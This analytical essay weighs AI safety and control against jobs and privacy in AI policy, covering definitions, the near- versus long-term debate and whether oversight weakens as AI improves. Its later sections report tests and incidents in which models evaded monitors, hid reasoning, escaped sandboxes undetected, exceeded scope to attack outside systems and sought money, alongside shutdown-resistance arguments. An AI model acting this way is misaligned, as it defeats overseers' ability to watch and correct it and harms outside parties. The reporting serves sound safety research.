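# Safety and control of human-level and superhuman AI compared with jobs and privacy in AI policy

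## The two sets of concerns and the terms used for them

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy is the body of laws, budgets and public institutions through which governments try to gain the benefits of AI and limit its harms. Two sets of concerns compete for priority in it. Job and privacy concerns are that AI displaces workers, lowers pay, or exposes and exploits personal information. Safety and control concerns are that highly capable AI may act against human intentions and that people may be unable to correct or stop it. Researchers and politicians have argued for more than a decade about how much attention each deserves, and the debate has intensified as AI has approached human ability.

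Suppose a legislature sets up an AI office with money for forty staff and no prospect of more for three years. The office could hire labour economists to find out which occupations are losing work, and investigators to inspect what companies do with people's data. Or it could hire engineers to test whether frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, can break into computer networks or evade their operators' commands. A security engineer might be useful for both kinds of work, but a labour economist mostly would not. Splitting the posts twenty and twenty is a judgement too, though it looks neutral, and it is right only if the twentieth hire on each side does about as much good.

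The International AI Safety Report is a scientific review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with contributions from more than 100 experts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the review's scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capability. It dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had covered, but kept effects on the labour market. Its stated reasons for the narrower scope were that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, address the wider questions. Because the report covers jobs but not privacy, the two concerns should not be treated as a single category.

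Jobs and privacy raise different questions. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) listed several about work: which jobs machines will take over and in what order, what will happen to the wages of less skilled workers, whether the gains will go to a few people, and how those without work would live. They added that unemployment differs from leisure because it is linked to unhappiness and isolation, so money alone might not repair the damage. They also asked what will happen to the right to privacy once software can interpret the output of surveillance cameras, phone lines and emails. Workplace monitoring involves both jobs and privacy, since the employer who collects the data also sets the pay.

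### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Human-level AI is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

In practice, people use these terms more loosely. Russell and his co-authors described the long-term goal of some researchers as systems that learn with human-like breadth and surpass people in "most cognitive tasks", which already goes beyond matching them. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", far more than the usual definition requires. The progressive news site Common Dreams noted in its report on Wang's post that President Donald Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general. Anyone reading a bill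 or speech on the subject therefore has to check which meaning it uses.

A deeper difficulty is that "human-level" does not refer to a single threshold. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof as correct a day later.

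That same week, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, reported how 18 models had done on 544 questions that people find easy. One of them shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers put them to each model repeatedly, which lets them keep three scores apart:

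- On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly.
- With four tries, and credit for any success, the same five models solved every family.
- When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Small error rates compound, so a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time if its errors are random. The errors here were not random, since 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception. Extra reasoning time also helped much less with pictures than with text.

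Kelly and colleagues kept only exam questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong in the spring of 2026, so the scores don't show how common such weaknesses are in ordinary use. But other researchers have found weaknesses in the same area. Bengio and his co-authors had named counting objects in an image as a weak point in February, and *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions chosen because ordinary people can reliably answer them, also found consistent weaknesses.

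In November 2026, AI could outpace a professional in number theory, but it was still unclear whether it could reliably count mugs. Researchers call this profile "jagged". A law that took effect "when AI reaches human level" would therefore have no identifiable start date. Its drafters would need a measurable trigger, such as a particular test result, and much of what the law did would depend on the choice of test.

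Which score matters also depends on the concern. Someone attacking a computer network can try a hundred times and needs only one success, so the relevant score is the model's best performance over many attempts. An employer who uses a model for bookkeeping needs the books to be right every month. Kelly and colleagues note that many automated workflows can use a model only if people are confident that it will not fail. A model could therefore be dangerous in one field while it is still a poor replacement for a worker in another, and silly mistakes are weak evidence that a model is harmless.

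### Alignment, loss of control and existential risk

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system's goals and behaviour to match what people want. In the standard example of failure, an owner tells a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can empty its own container, so it repeatedly empties the dirt onto the floor and cleans it up again. It has followed its instruction perfectly, and the fault lies with the owner, who wanted a clean floor but asked for dirt to be collected. Russell and colleagues, who retell the example, expect alignment to get harder as tasks get broader. Nobody can currently turn even a body of law into a formula for a machine to follow, and a literal version would work badly anyway, because legislators assume that the people interpreting their laws will apply shared values.

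Control is about what happens after such a mistake. Russell and his co-authors phrase it as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" Alignment and control can partly substitute for each other. People who could always switch a system off could tolerate some errors in its goals, and a perfectly aligned system would seldom need switching off.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Nearly everyone who uses the term means something close to this, but definitions vary considerably. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, collected definitions from laws, official reports and academic papers and found no consensus. Some authors think the danger begins only with superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Some write about losing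 control and others about losing oversight, which is a weaker condition because a person might be unable to follow what a system is doing but still be able to unplug it.

Authors also differ on whether lost control can be regained. A code of practice under the European Union's AI Act leaves room for recovery. Bengio and his co-authors used a stricter definition in 2026, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is looser. Its list of qualifying behaviour includes acting contrary to instructions and operating beyond the scope that the designers intended, which, read literally, covers a shop's chatbot that grants a refund against the rules.

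To bring some order into this, Stix and colleagues took twelve scenarios from the literature and placed them on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They then drew three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. It stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for an event of national importance.
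- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and as permanent as an event can be, as in human extinction.

The positions on the chart are rough because the researchers used economic impact as a stand-in for both axes, and they warn that none of the boundaries is exact. The degrees still matter for the office with forty posts. Regulators of ordinary products already handle problems like deviations by collecting reports and ordering repairs. After a strict loss of control, nobody would be left to collect reports, so any money for it has to go into prevention. Some arguments also arise because people mean different degrees of lost control. One person may count a dozen incidents in the past year while another says there has never been one, even though they may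 agree on every fact.

Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. It overlaps with loss of control, but neither contains the other. A bounded loss of control could do terrible damage that people eventually repair, while a group that used a perfectly obedient AI to design a pathogen could create an existential risk without any loss of control. Even a permanent loss of control need not mean extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes irreversible cases that range in severity from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity, with the resulting state locked in indefinitely.

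Official documents often use a wider category. One example is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors come from Chinese technology companies and from universities and institutes in several other countries. It defines "catastrophic and existential risks" together, as widespread consequences that are hard to reverse and may threaten humanity's long-term survival and development. Under the narrower definition, a disaster that killed millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would be catastrophic but not existential, so a probability estimate for one kind of risk should not be used for the other.

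### "Near-term" and "long-term"

Much of the literature divides these subjects into "near-term" and "long-term" issues. Data privacy, biased algorithms and accidents with self-driving cars are usually classed as near-term, and AGI and superintelligence as long-term. The 2016 White House report on AI, for instance, treated long-term concerns and AGI as the same thing. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also used the division, with jobs and privacy under short-term research and superintelligence under long-term research, but the two categories overlapped from the start. Verification, validity, security and control are headings in both. The short-term section on control covers cars and weapons, and the long-term one covers systems that would resist being switched off.

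*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) examines how other authors have defined the two labels and finds that the labels merge four separate scales. Capability is how advanced the AI is. Impact, as the paper uses the term, is how soon the effects on society occur. Certainty is how well people understand the issue, as opposed to having to speculate about it. Extremity is how large the harm could be. An issue can be low on one scale and high on another, so the two labels don't divide issues cleanly.

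Their evidence is a handful of quoted definitions, which shows that the confusion exists but not how common it is. In one of them, the policy researcher Miles Brundage defines near-term issues by time, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced. A harm that today's software causes but that only appears in twenty years fits neither definition.

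Such slips affect debates. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, and presented a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case never depended on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important the problem is and whether anyone can do useful work on it now, which the exchange over dates largely missed.

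Three cases illustrate the scales. Prunkl and Whittlestone did not rate these cases, and a reasonable person could disagree with some of the ratings.

| Scale | Biased hiring software | AI-assisted cyberattacks | Takeover by superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Low: the systems of a decade ago are enough | Middle to high: current models help, and better ones would help more | Far beyond current models |
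| Impact | Immediate, though the effect on a career can last decades | Immediate and continuing | Later, at a disputed date, and then permanent |
| Certainty | High: the mechanism is familiar | High that attacks happen, lower on how much AI adds to them | Low: nobody has observed the conditions for it |
| Extremity | Serious for each rejected applicant, and large in total if many employers use one product | From a stolen account to a failure of critical infrastructure | The greatest possible |

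The outer two columns resemble the familiar clusters, though biased hiring software fits its cluster imperfectly. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible effects on inequality, and whether AI that relies on large amounts of data is already changing what people regard as private. If so, some harms from simple present-day software belong near the far end of the impact scale. Dividing concerns into two groups obscures this, and the two researchers suspect that it has led their field to neglect the lasting effects of present systems.

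Cyberattacks fit neither cluster. They are near-term because they are already happening, but they also become more dangerous as models improve, and at the extreme they threaten the systems a country runs on. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in real attacks. That evidence comes from security analyses by AI companies, which see attacks on their own services and may miss others. In the forty-post office, a cybersecurity team could be placed under either heading, so whoever draws up the organisation chart could make one side of the budget look bigger without changing anyone's work.

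The older label "long-term" fits a takeover by superintelligence well in two respects, the AI capability it would require and its uncertainty. The World Internet Conference sets catastrophic and existential risks apart because the conditions that could trigger them are poorly understood, whereas misuse, false information and failures of critical systems have already done considerable harm, and effects on employment are building up gradually. The label fits less well on timing than it used to. In 2020, a machine that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would clearly have counted as "much more advanced" AI. Forecasters now disagree over whether human-level AI is a few years or decades away, and calling the risk "long-term" assumes the longer estimate.

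Capability and impact describe a problem, while certainty and extremity come closer to describing why people choose to work on it. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the tension between certainty and extremity perhaps drives the whole divide. People who put certainty first will work on harms that are already visible. The computer scientist Andrew Ng gave the best-known version of this view when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there. Others look first at the size of the possible loss and accept that their work will be more speculative. Moral views also affect the choice, such as whether the worst-off have a prior claim, or whether people alive today count for more than people not yet born. Two legislators could therefore accept every entry in the table and still divide the forty posts differently.

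### Objections to the labels

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, object to the terms "near-term" and "long-term" as inaccurate and potentially insulting. They argue that "near-term" is inaccurate because bias, inequality and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, and that it can belittle people who put those problems first by hinting that they are short-sighted. They argue that "long-term" flatters people who apply it to themselves by implying that they see further than others. The researchers think this term is probably also inaccurate, since failures of control could do significant harm within a decade, if they have not done so already.

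The terms "safety" and "alignment" also have problems. If "safety" covers only the risk of extinction, then it excludes bias in the software that police use, even though the people affected would expect that to count as a safety matter. "Alignment" can be a euphemism, because calling it a "misalignment" when a program unfairly damages someone's chances of a job or credit makes a wrong sound like a mechanical fault. The word also suggests that engineers could match two well-defined things, although people want conflicting things and an AI system that suits one setting may not suit another.

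These objections are fair, and the one about "safety" also applies to "safety and control", though less strongly because "control" names the specific worry. But the two sets of concerns are still different. Bristow and colleagues identify a root disagreement beneath the stereotypes. One camp generally expects that, if development continues, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that nobody can control. The other thinks the chance of that in the foreseeable future is negligible, if it is possible at all. Better labels would make this factual disagreement easier to see but would not resolve it.

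### From the 2015 letter to autumn 2026

In January 2015, leading researchers signed an open letter calling for work on making AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). The attached research agenda, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, covered both sets of concerns, including unemployment and privacy as well as superintelligence. Bostrom and Etzioni, who would be on opposite sides a year later, are both listed as signatories to the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

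The tone had changed by March 2023, when the same institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, but some researchers criticised it sharply, arguing that it favoured speculative risks over harms the industry was already causing. This complaint is now known as the distraction argument. In May, hundreds of experts and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that published the statement, said that societies could manage several risks at once. In *Now, Later, and Lasting*, Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) described a "growing divide" between people who focus on short-term effects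 and those who focus on long-term ones, and called both kinds of effect critically important.

Public concern surged in autumn 2026, this time with elected politicians among the loudest voices. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. After the Riemann proof in November, Wang warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, and Representative Yassamin Ansari said that reining in the frontier laboratories should be the top priority in Congress. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied that no superintelligence was coming and that the danger lay in the people who control the technology. A Common Dreams article gave most of its space to those calling for a pause, but it also included the related point that AI can already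 carry out mass surveillance and monitor people at work, which adds to the power of governments and corporations whether or not smarter AI ever arrives.

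## The argument for shifting priorities, and whether control gets harder as AI improves

Calls like Ansari's for Congress to put the frontier laboratories first rest on an argument that speeches seldom spell out. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. As AI approaches and passes the ability of the people who oversee it, those people become less able to check, correct or stop it.
2. A failure of control could do far more harm than lost jobs or lost privacy, and the harm could be irreversible.
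3. AI capable of such a failure is likely enough, and could arrive soon enough, to matter now.
4. Safeguards take years to build.

Therefore the share of governance effort that goes to safety and control should rise as AI approaches human level.

The conclusion is fairly modest because it supports a shift toward safety without specifying how large it should be. An office with forty engineers would follow it by raising the number working on safety from twenty to twenty-four, or from two to four. People who accept the conclusion also rely on different premises. When the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, as Common Dreams reported in November 2026, the urgency came from premises 3 and 4. The rest of this section tests only premise 1, and the next section covers severity, probability and preparation time.

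Premise 1 has a cautious version, that supervision gets harder and more expensive as AI improves, and a bold version, that past some point nobody can supervise it at all. The cautious version is enough for a government deciding only whether to raise the share, although much of the writing on superintelligence defends the bold one.

### Why better AI might be harder to control

The classic case comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning step by step. It starts from the difficulty people have in specifying what they want, as with the robot vacuum cleaner. The same problem arises with frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, once gave a model a hacking test that a configuration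 mistake had made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it strayed outside the exercise and set off a security alert at the institute, though it did no damage. The testers wanted to measure the model's skill, but they had asked it for a solution.

People could fix a badly specified goal like any other bug, unless the system resisted. Bostrom's "instrumental convergence thesis" offers a reason it might. The thesis holds that almost any final goal gives a system reasons to pursue the same few intermediate goals, including staying in operation, gaining resources, thinking better and keeping its present goals. Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep people away from the switch, even if it has no fear of death. A system also has a reason to resist being given a new goal,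 because it can expect to achieve less of its old one after the change. Bostrom therefore holds that an unfriendly superintelligence "would prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences", as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

A system can have a reason to resist being shut down without resisting. A chess program has a goal of sorts, but it doesn't resist when someone closes the window, because it considers only moves on the board. The off switch can affect a system's plans only if the system can plan ahead and represent its overseers. This connects the thesis to premise 1, since the incentive is there from the beginning but only fairly capable systems can act on it.

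Russell doesn't think resistance is inevitable. He proposes building machines that are unsure what people want, and a small calculation shows why this could work. Suppose a robot has a plan whose value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60.

- If the robot goes ahead without asking, the plan is worth +10 on average.
- If it switches itself off, the result is 0.
- If it proposes the plan and lets the owner decide, the owner stops the bad plans, which are 40% of the total, for a result of 0. The other 60% are worth +30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = +18.

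The robot therefore does best, by its own standard, when it lets the owner control the switch. In general, if U is the unknown value of the plan, asking yields the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than either the average of U or zero.

But this calculation assumes that the owner can tell good plans from bad ones. If the owner misjudges a fraction *e* of plans, good and bad alike, the value of asking falls to 18 − 26*e*. Above an error rate of roughly 31%, the robot does better to go ahead without asking. So even a robot whose only goal is to serve its owner has less reason to defer as its plans become harder for the owner to understand.

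The remaining mechanism is that overseers cannot judge work they don't understand. The Riemann proof is an exception, because people can know it is correct without reading it. People can verify work far beyond their own ability if someone can state exactly what counts as correct and a machine can test for it. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this. A plan to reorganise a ministry has no such checker, and writing one would require a precise definition of a good ministry, which is the same difficulty as in the vacuum cleaner example.

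*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists "insufficient variety" as one way to lose control, alongside misaligned goals and goals that nobody can reset. Unlike the other two, it doesn't depend on the machine's goals. In control theory, variety is the number of different responses available to a controller. An operator with only an off switch has two, leaving the system on or shutting it down, and may be helpless against a system that misbehaves in a hundred ways while also running a hospital's records.

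Swoboda and colleagues describe a further step in the classic argument, in which an AI that can improve itself does so repeatedly, soon becomes superintelligent, and can then anticipate whatever people try. Unlike the cautious version of premise 1, the bold version needs something like this step.

Some of the difficulty of control may also be specific to neural networks. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) argues that AI with a more structured internal organisation could be inspected and edited directly, and that there is no compelling reason why AI must be incomprehensible. That may be right, but the frontier models people have to oversee now are neural networks with enormous numbers of parameters.

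### How oversight held up in 2026

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing by examining its actions, outputs and other evidence. The monitor is typically a second AI model that reviews what the first one does and often also reads its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarizes the results of 25 expert interviews and a literature review, which the institute published in May 2026. It reports that existing oversight methods largely work well for today's systems, but only because of features that future systems may lack, such as reasoning in readable text and a limited ability to game tests. The institute counted more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. The experts disagreed about several of them, including whether developers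 will move to designs in which a model reasons entirely in its internal state, and whether watching actions alone would be enough to prevent harm.

On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported measurements showing that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the figures from three experiments in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

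In one test, researchers gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed only problems that would take about six. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning misses anything the model works out without writing. In another test, researchers told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they struggled to keep doing so when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.

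In the third experiment, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. A monitor watched only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model tested, which AISI calls DERWENT without naming its developer, did so in 32%.

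The 45% figure excludes the runs in which Claude refused to try, which were 64% of its total. If the refusals were spread evenly over the sandboxes, Claude got out undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the models were following instructions. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI has no figures on how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

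These tests are still the closest thing to a direct trial of premise 1, because they compare successive generations of models on the same tasks. They support the cautious version of the premise for two kinds of oversight, reading a model's reasoning and watching its actions. They give much weaker evidence about superhuman AI. A trend over a few generations may change, and DERWENT's lower score is a slight sign of that. Monitors are also models, so they can improve too, and in that case the gap between the monitor and the model it watches is what matters.

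The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed building on that by using well-behaved AI to help people keep ahead of AI that misbehaves. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, replies that even this plan needs a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak has no good way to set one. Mowshowitz adds that Barak himself expects people to lose control on the present path.

A model can also behave better while becoming harder to monitor. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment warnings as its predecessor in OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The model was also far better at controlling its visible reasoning, and sometimes reduced it when it recognized that it was being monitored. The drop in warnings is evidence of better behavior only if the monitoring still works as well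 as before.

The same article reports a more encouraging AISI result on correction. In simulated exercises, Astra exceeded its permitted scope and completed an attack on outside parties in 29.2% of runs, up from 6.3% for its predecessor. But the rate fell substantially when the instructions explicitly stated what was off limits.

Some protections have clearly got stronger. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. They still found some weakness in every system they tested. These rules also mostly stop people from misusing a model, which is a different problem from a model obeying its user less.

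### Anthropic's test incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. They hadn't been told which systems were in bounds. They ran without the usual safeguards for about 10 to 34 hours at a time.

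Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. After a closer look, it withdrew that view and faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that favoured continuing and for persisting with the task even when this could cause harm.

In the most informative work, researchers reran incidents by restarting a model partway through and editing the evidence in front of it. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, acknowledged possible harm more readily as the evidence of a real network got stronger, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. An internal research model had stopped during the actual incident after recognising that its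 surroundings were real, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

This partly fits Bostrom and Russell's account. The goal was incomplete, because nobody had written down the boundaries, and Mythos 5 tried to get money when a step in its plan required it, which is resource acquisition on a very small scale. But Anthropic did not find that the models concealed their actions, coordinated with each other or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. In some cases the model tried to stop the task, which a system with a strong drive to keep operating would be unlikely to do. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for a way to abort and broke into outside systems after failing to find one.

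Newer models also did better. In a simulated copy of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was a simulation.

The clearest lesson from the incidents is that people noticed them late. The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, after a first search of its records had missed it. Tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as bad. Claude did the closer reading that 9.2 million of them needed, a task too large for any human staff. Oversight of frontier models therefore already relies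 on other models, before anyone has built a superhuman system. These findings are also Anthropic's assessment of its own product, so the independent investigation it has agreed with METR, an outside evaluator, will be stronger evidence when it appears.

Both sets of evidence have made some earlier scepticism outdated. AISI's results show that a model's written reasoning leaves out some of its work, and that the amount a model can do without writing it down is growing. These results count directly against an essay in the online magazine Persuasion, which argued that chatbots have made computers more transparent than ever because anyone can click on the "thinking" indicator and read the deliberations.

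El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, wrote that nobody had observed intractable, lethal misalignment, and that is still true. El Louadi also argued that models' tendency to flatter their users shows excessive deference, the opposite of what Bostrom's thesis predicts. The incidents complicate that point, since a model can defer too much to the person who set the task and still act recklessly towards everyone else.

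### Whether institutions can keep control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think premise 1 misidentifies what control depends on. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes capability (what a system can do) from power (how far it can change the world). They argue that people's power comes more from tools than from raw intelligence. They call the usual concept of superintelligence, in which enough intelligence makes a system unstoppable, incoherent because it conflates capability with power.

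On this view, institutions decide how much power an AI system gets. A bank can let a model draft payments without letting it send them. Other methods include audits, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers that halt a process automatically, and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. None of these methods requires an overseer smarter than the system. *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor list in *At a glance*, makes a related point in its title. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI control to become a large part of ordinary work.

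In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives another reason to doubt that AI will get very far ahead of people in most work, which is that "most tasks aren't like chess". People lose to machines at chess because they can't compute enough moves. In writing, the task itself limits how well anyone can do, so AI has less room to surpass the best human writers. Medical research is limited by what anyone knows, and more thinking cannot fully replace experiments. In Yascha Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan says he expects AI's large effects to take decades, but he calls existential threats a valid worry and welcomes research on them.

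The incidents at Anthropic support much of this. The company believes that none would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and its new live monitors reliably caught the same behaviour in later trials. Network isolation and live monitoring are ordinary engineering measures of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and neither requires solving alignment first.

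A common reply is that institutions depend on enforcement. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that licensing, liability and sanctions work only if the state can compel obedience, and that a true superintelligence might neutralise any attempt to limit it or manipulate people into compliance. This argument begs the question against Narayanan and Kapoor, because it assumes a kind of system they think is incoherent.

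A narrower reply is stronger. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that strong superiority on one or two dimensions might be enough for a decisive advantage. This claim doesn't require a general scale of intelligence, only a few dangerous tasks at which AI can far surpass people, as it has at chess. Mathematics has turned out to be more like chess than most people expected. Computer security is a plausible candidate, since much of it takes place inside machines that give quick feedback. Many institutional controls also depend on computer security. Software enforces the rule of least privilege, for example, so a system that is better than its keepers at finding software flaws is strong in the very skill needed to get past that control.

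Institutions also may not do what they are able to do. *Lab vs. Life*, a 2025 analysis of the essay, notes that the essay's forecast of slow change relies partly on people making the choices Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. A firm that gains by giving its AI wide access may choose otherwise. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects to inferring continuity with past technologies from gradual effects. The objection has some force for control, because a system that arrives gradually can still be hard to restrain.

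Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that premise 1 is conditional, because the overseers' lack of ability matters less where people restrict what AI can reach. The premise remains plausible for systems that have broad access or are good enough at breaking into things to get it.

### Whether people will have several chances to intervene

Many critics grant that superintelligence is possible but expect people to stop it in time. Steven Pinker's advice about a "Doomsday Computer" was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. But by 2023 he was warning of an existential risk, mainly from misuse. Blake Richards and colleagues argued that AI depends on people for electricity and chips, and would have to preserve humanity until the whole economy ran without human labour.

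Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people built it, gave up control of the resources it needs, fully automated the economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and failed to shut it down. People can intervene at each of these steps, so they can prevent the disaster.

Their reply separates the time before a superintelligence exists from the time after. They think most of the checkpoints are weak once it exists. A superintelligence could earn money, persuade people, break into systems it had no access to, and keep copies of itself elsewhere. It might also become so embedded in power grids and financial networks that shutting it down would do serious damage. But much of this follows from defining a superintelligence as far better than people at persuasion and planning, which nearly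 guarantees that it can get past human barriers. Their reply shows little about AI that is only human-level, or that is brilliant at some things and poor at others, and an off switch may work perfectly well for those systems.

Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before construction more promising, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. Models have developed new abilities unexpectedly, and methods for looking inside a model can give plausible but wrong explanations. No laboratory joined the six-month pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies that wouldn't pause when the economic benefits were still limited would do so once the benefits were larger.

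Having several checkpoints also gives less protection if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose there are five, and each has an 80% chance of stopping a disaster. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is about 1 in 3,000. If they all depend on the same thing, such as a monitor that shows people what the AI is doing, they fail together, and the chance of disaster stays at one in five. AISI has found that monitoring is getting harder, which matters because so many later decisions would rely on it.

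To follow Pinker's advice, a government would need people who can tell which systems are dangerous and check that nobody is building one. These people would work on the safety side of the forty-post office.

### Whether fixing human failings is enough

Another group of critics holds that AI becomes dangerous only in combination with human weakness, when someone deploys it recklessly, uses it maliciously or gives it a foolish instruction. One expert whom Swoboda and colleagues quote blamed "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". In their reconstruction, the "argument from human frailty", AI poses an existential risk only where there is some human failing, so people can reduce the risk by reducing the failings, which they already have other reasons to do. The conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which superintelligence takes over.

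The argument would appeal to a government with limited attention, because better-run companies and more careful regulators would help with both biased hiring software and loss of control. Swoboda and colleagues accept that this would reduce many serious risks. They object to the last step, because having a good reason to work on human failings doesn't justify neglecting everything else.

They also question what counts as a failing. Several teams of researchers might each act sensibly and still create a danger when someone combines their results. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is also a failing. But if every harm from technology results from a human failing by definition, then "reduce human failings" means no more than "prevent harm" and gives no guidance on how to do it.

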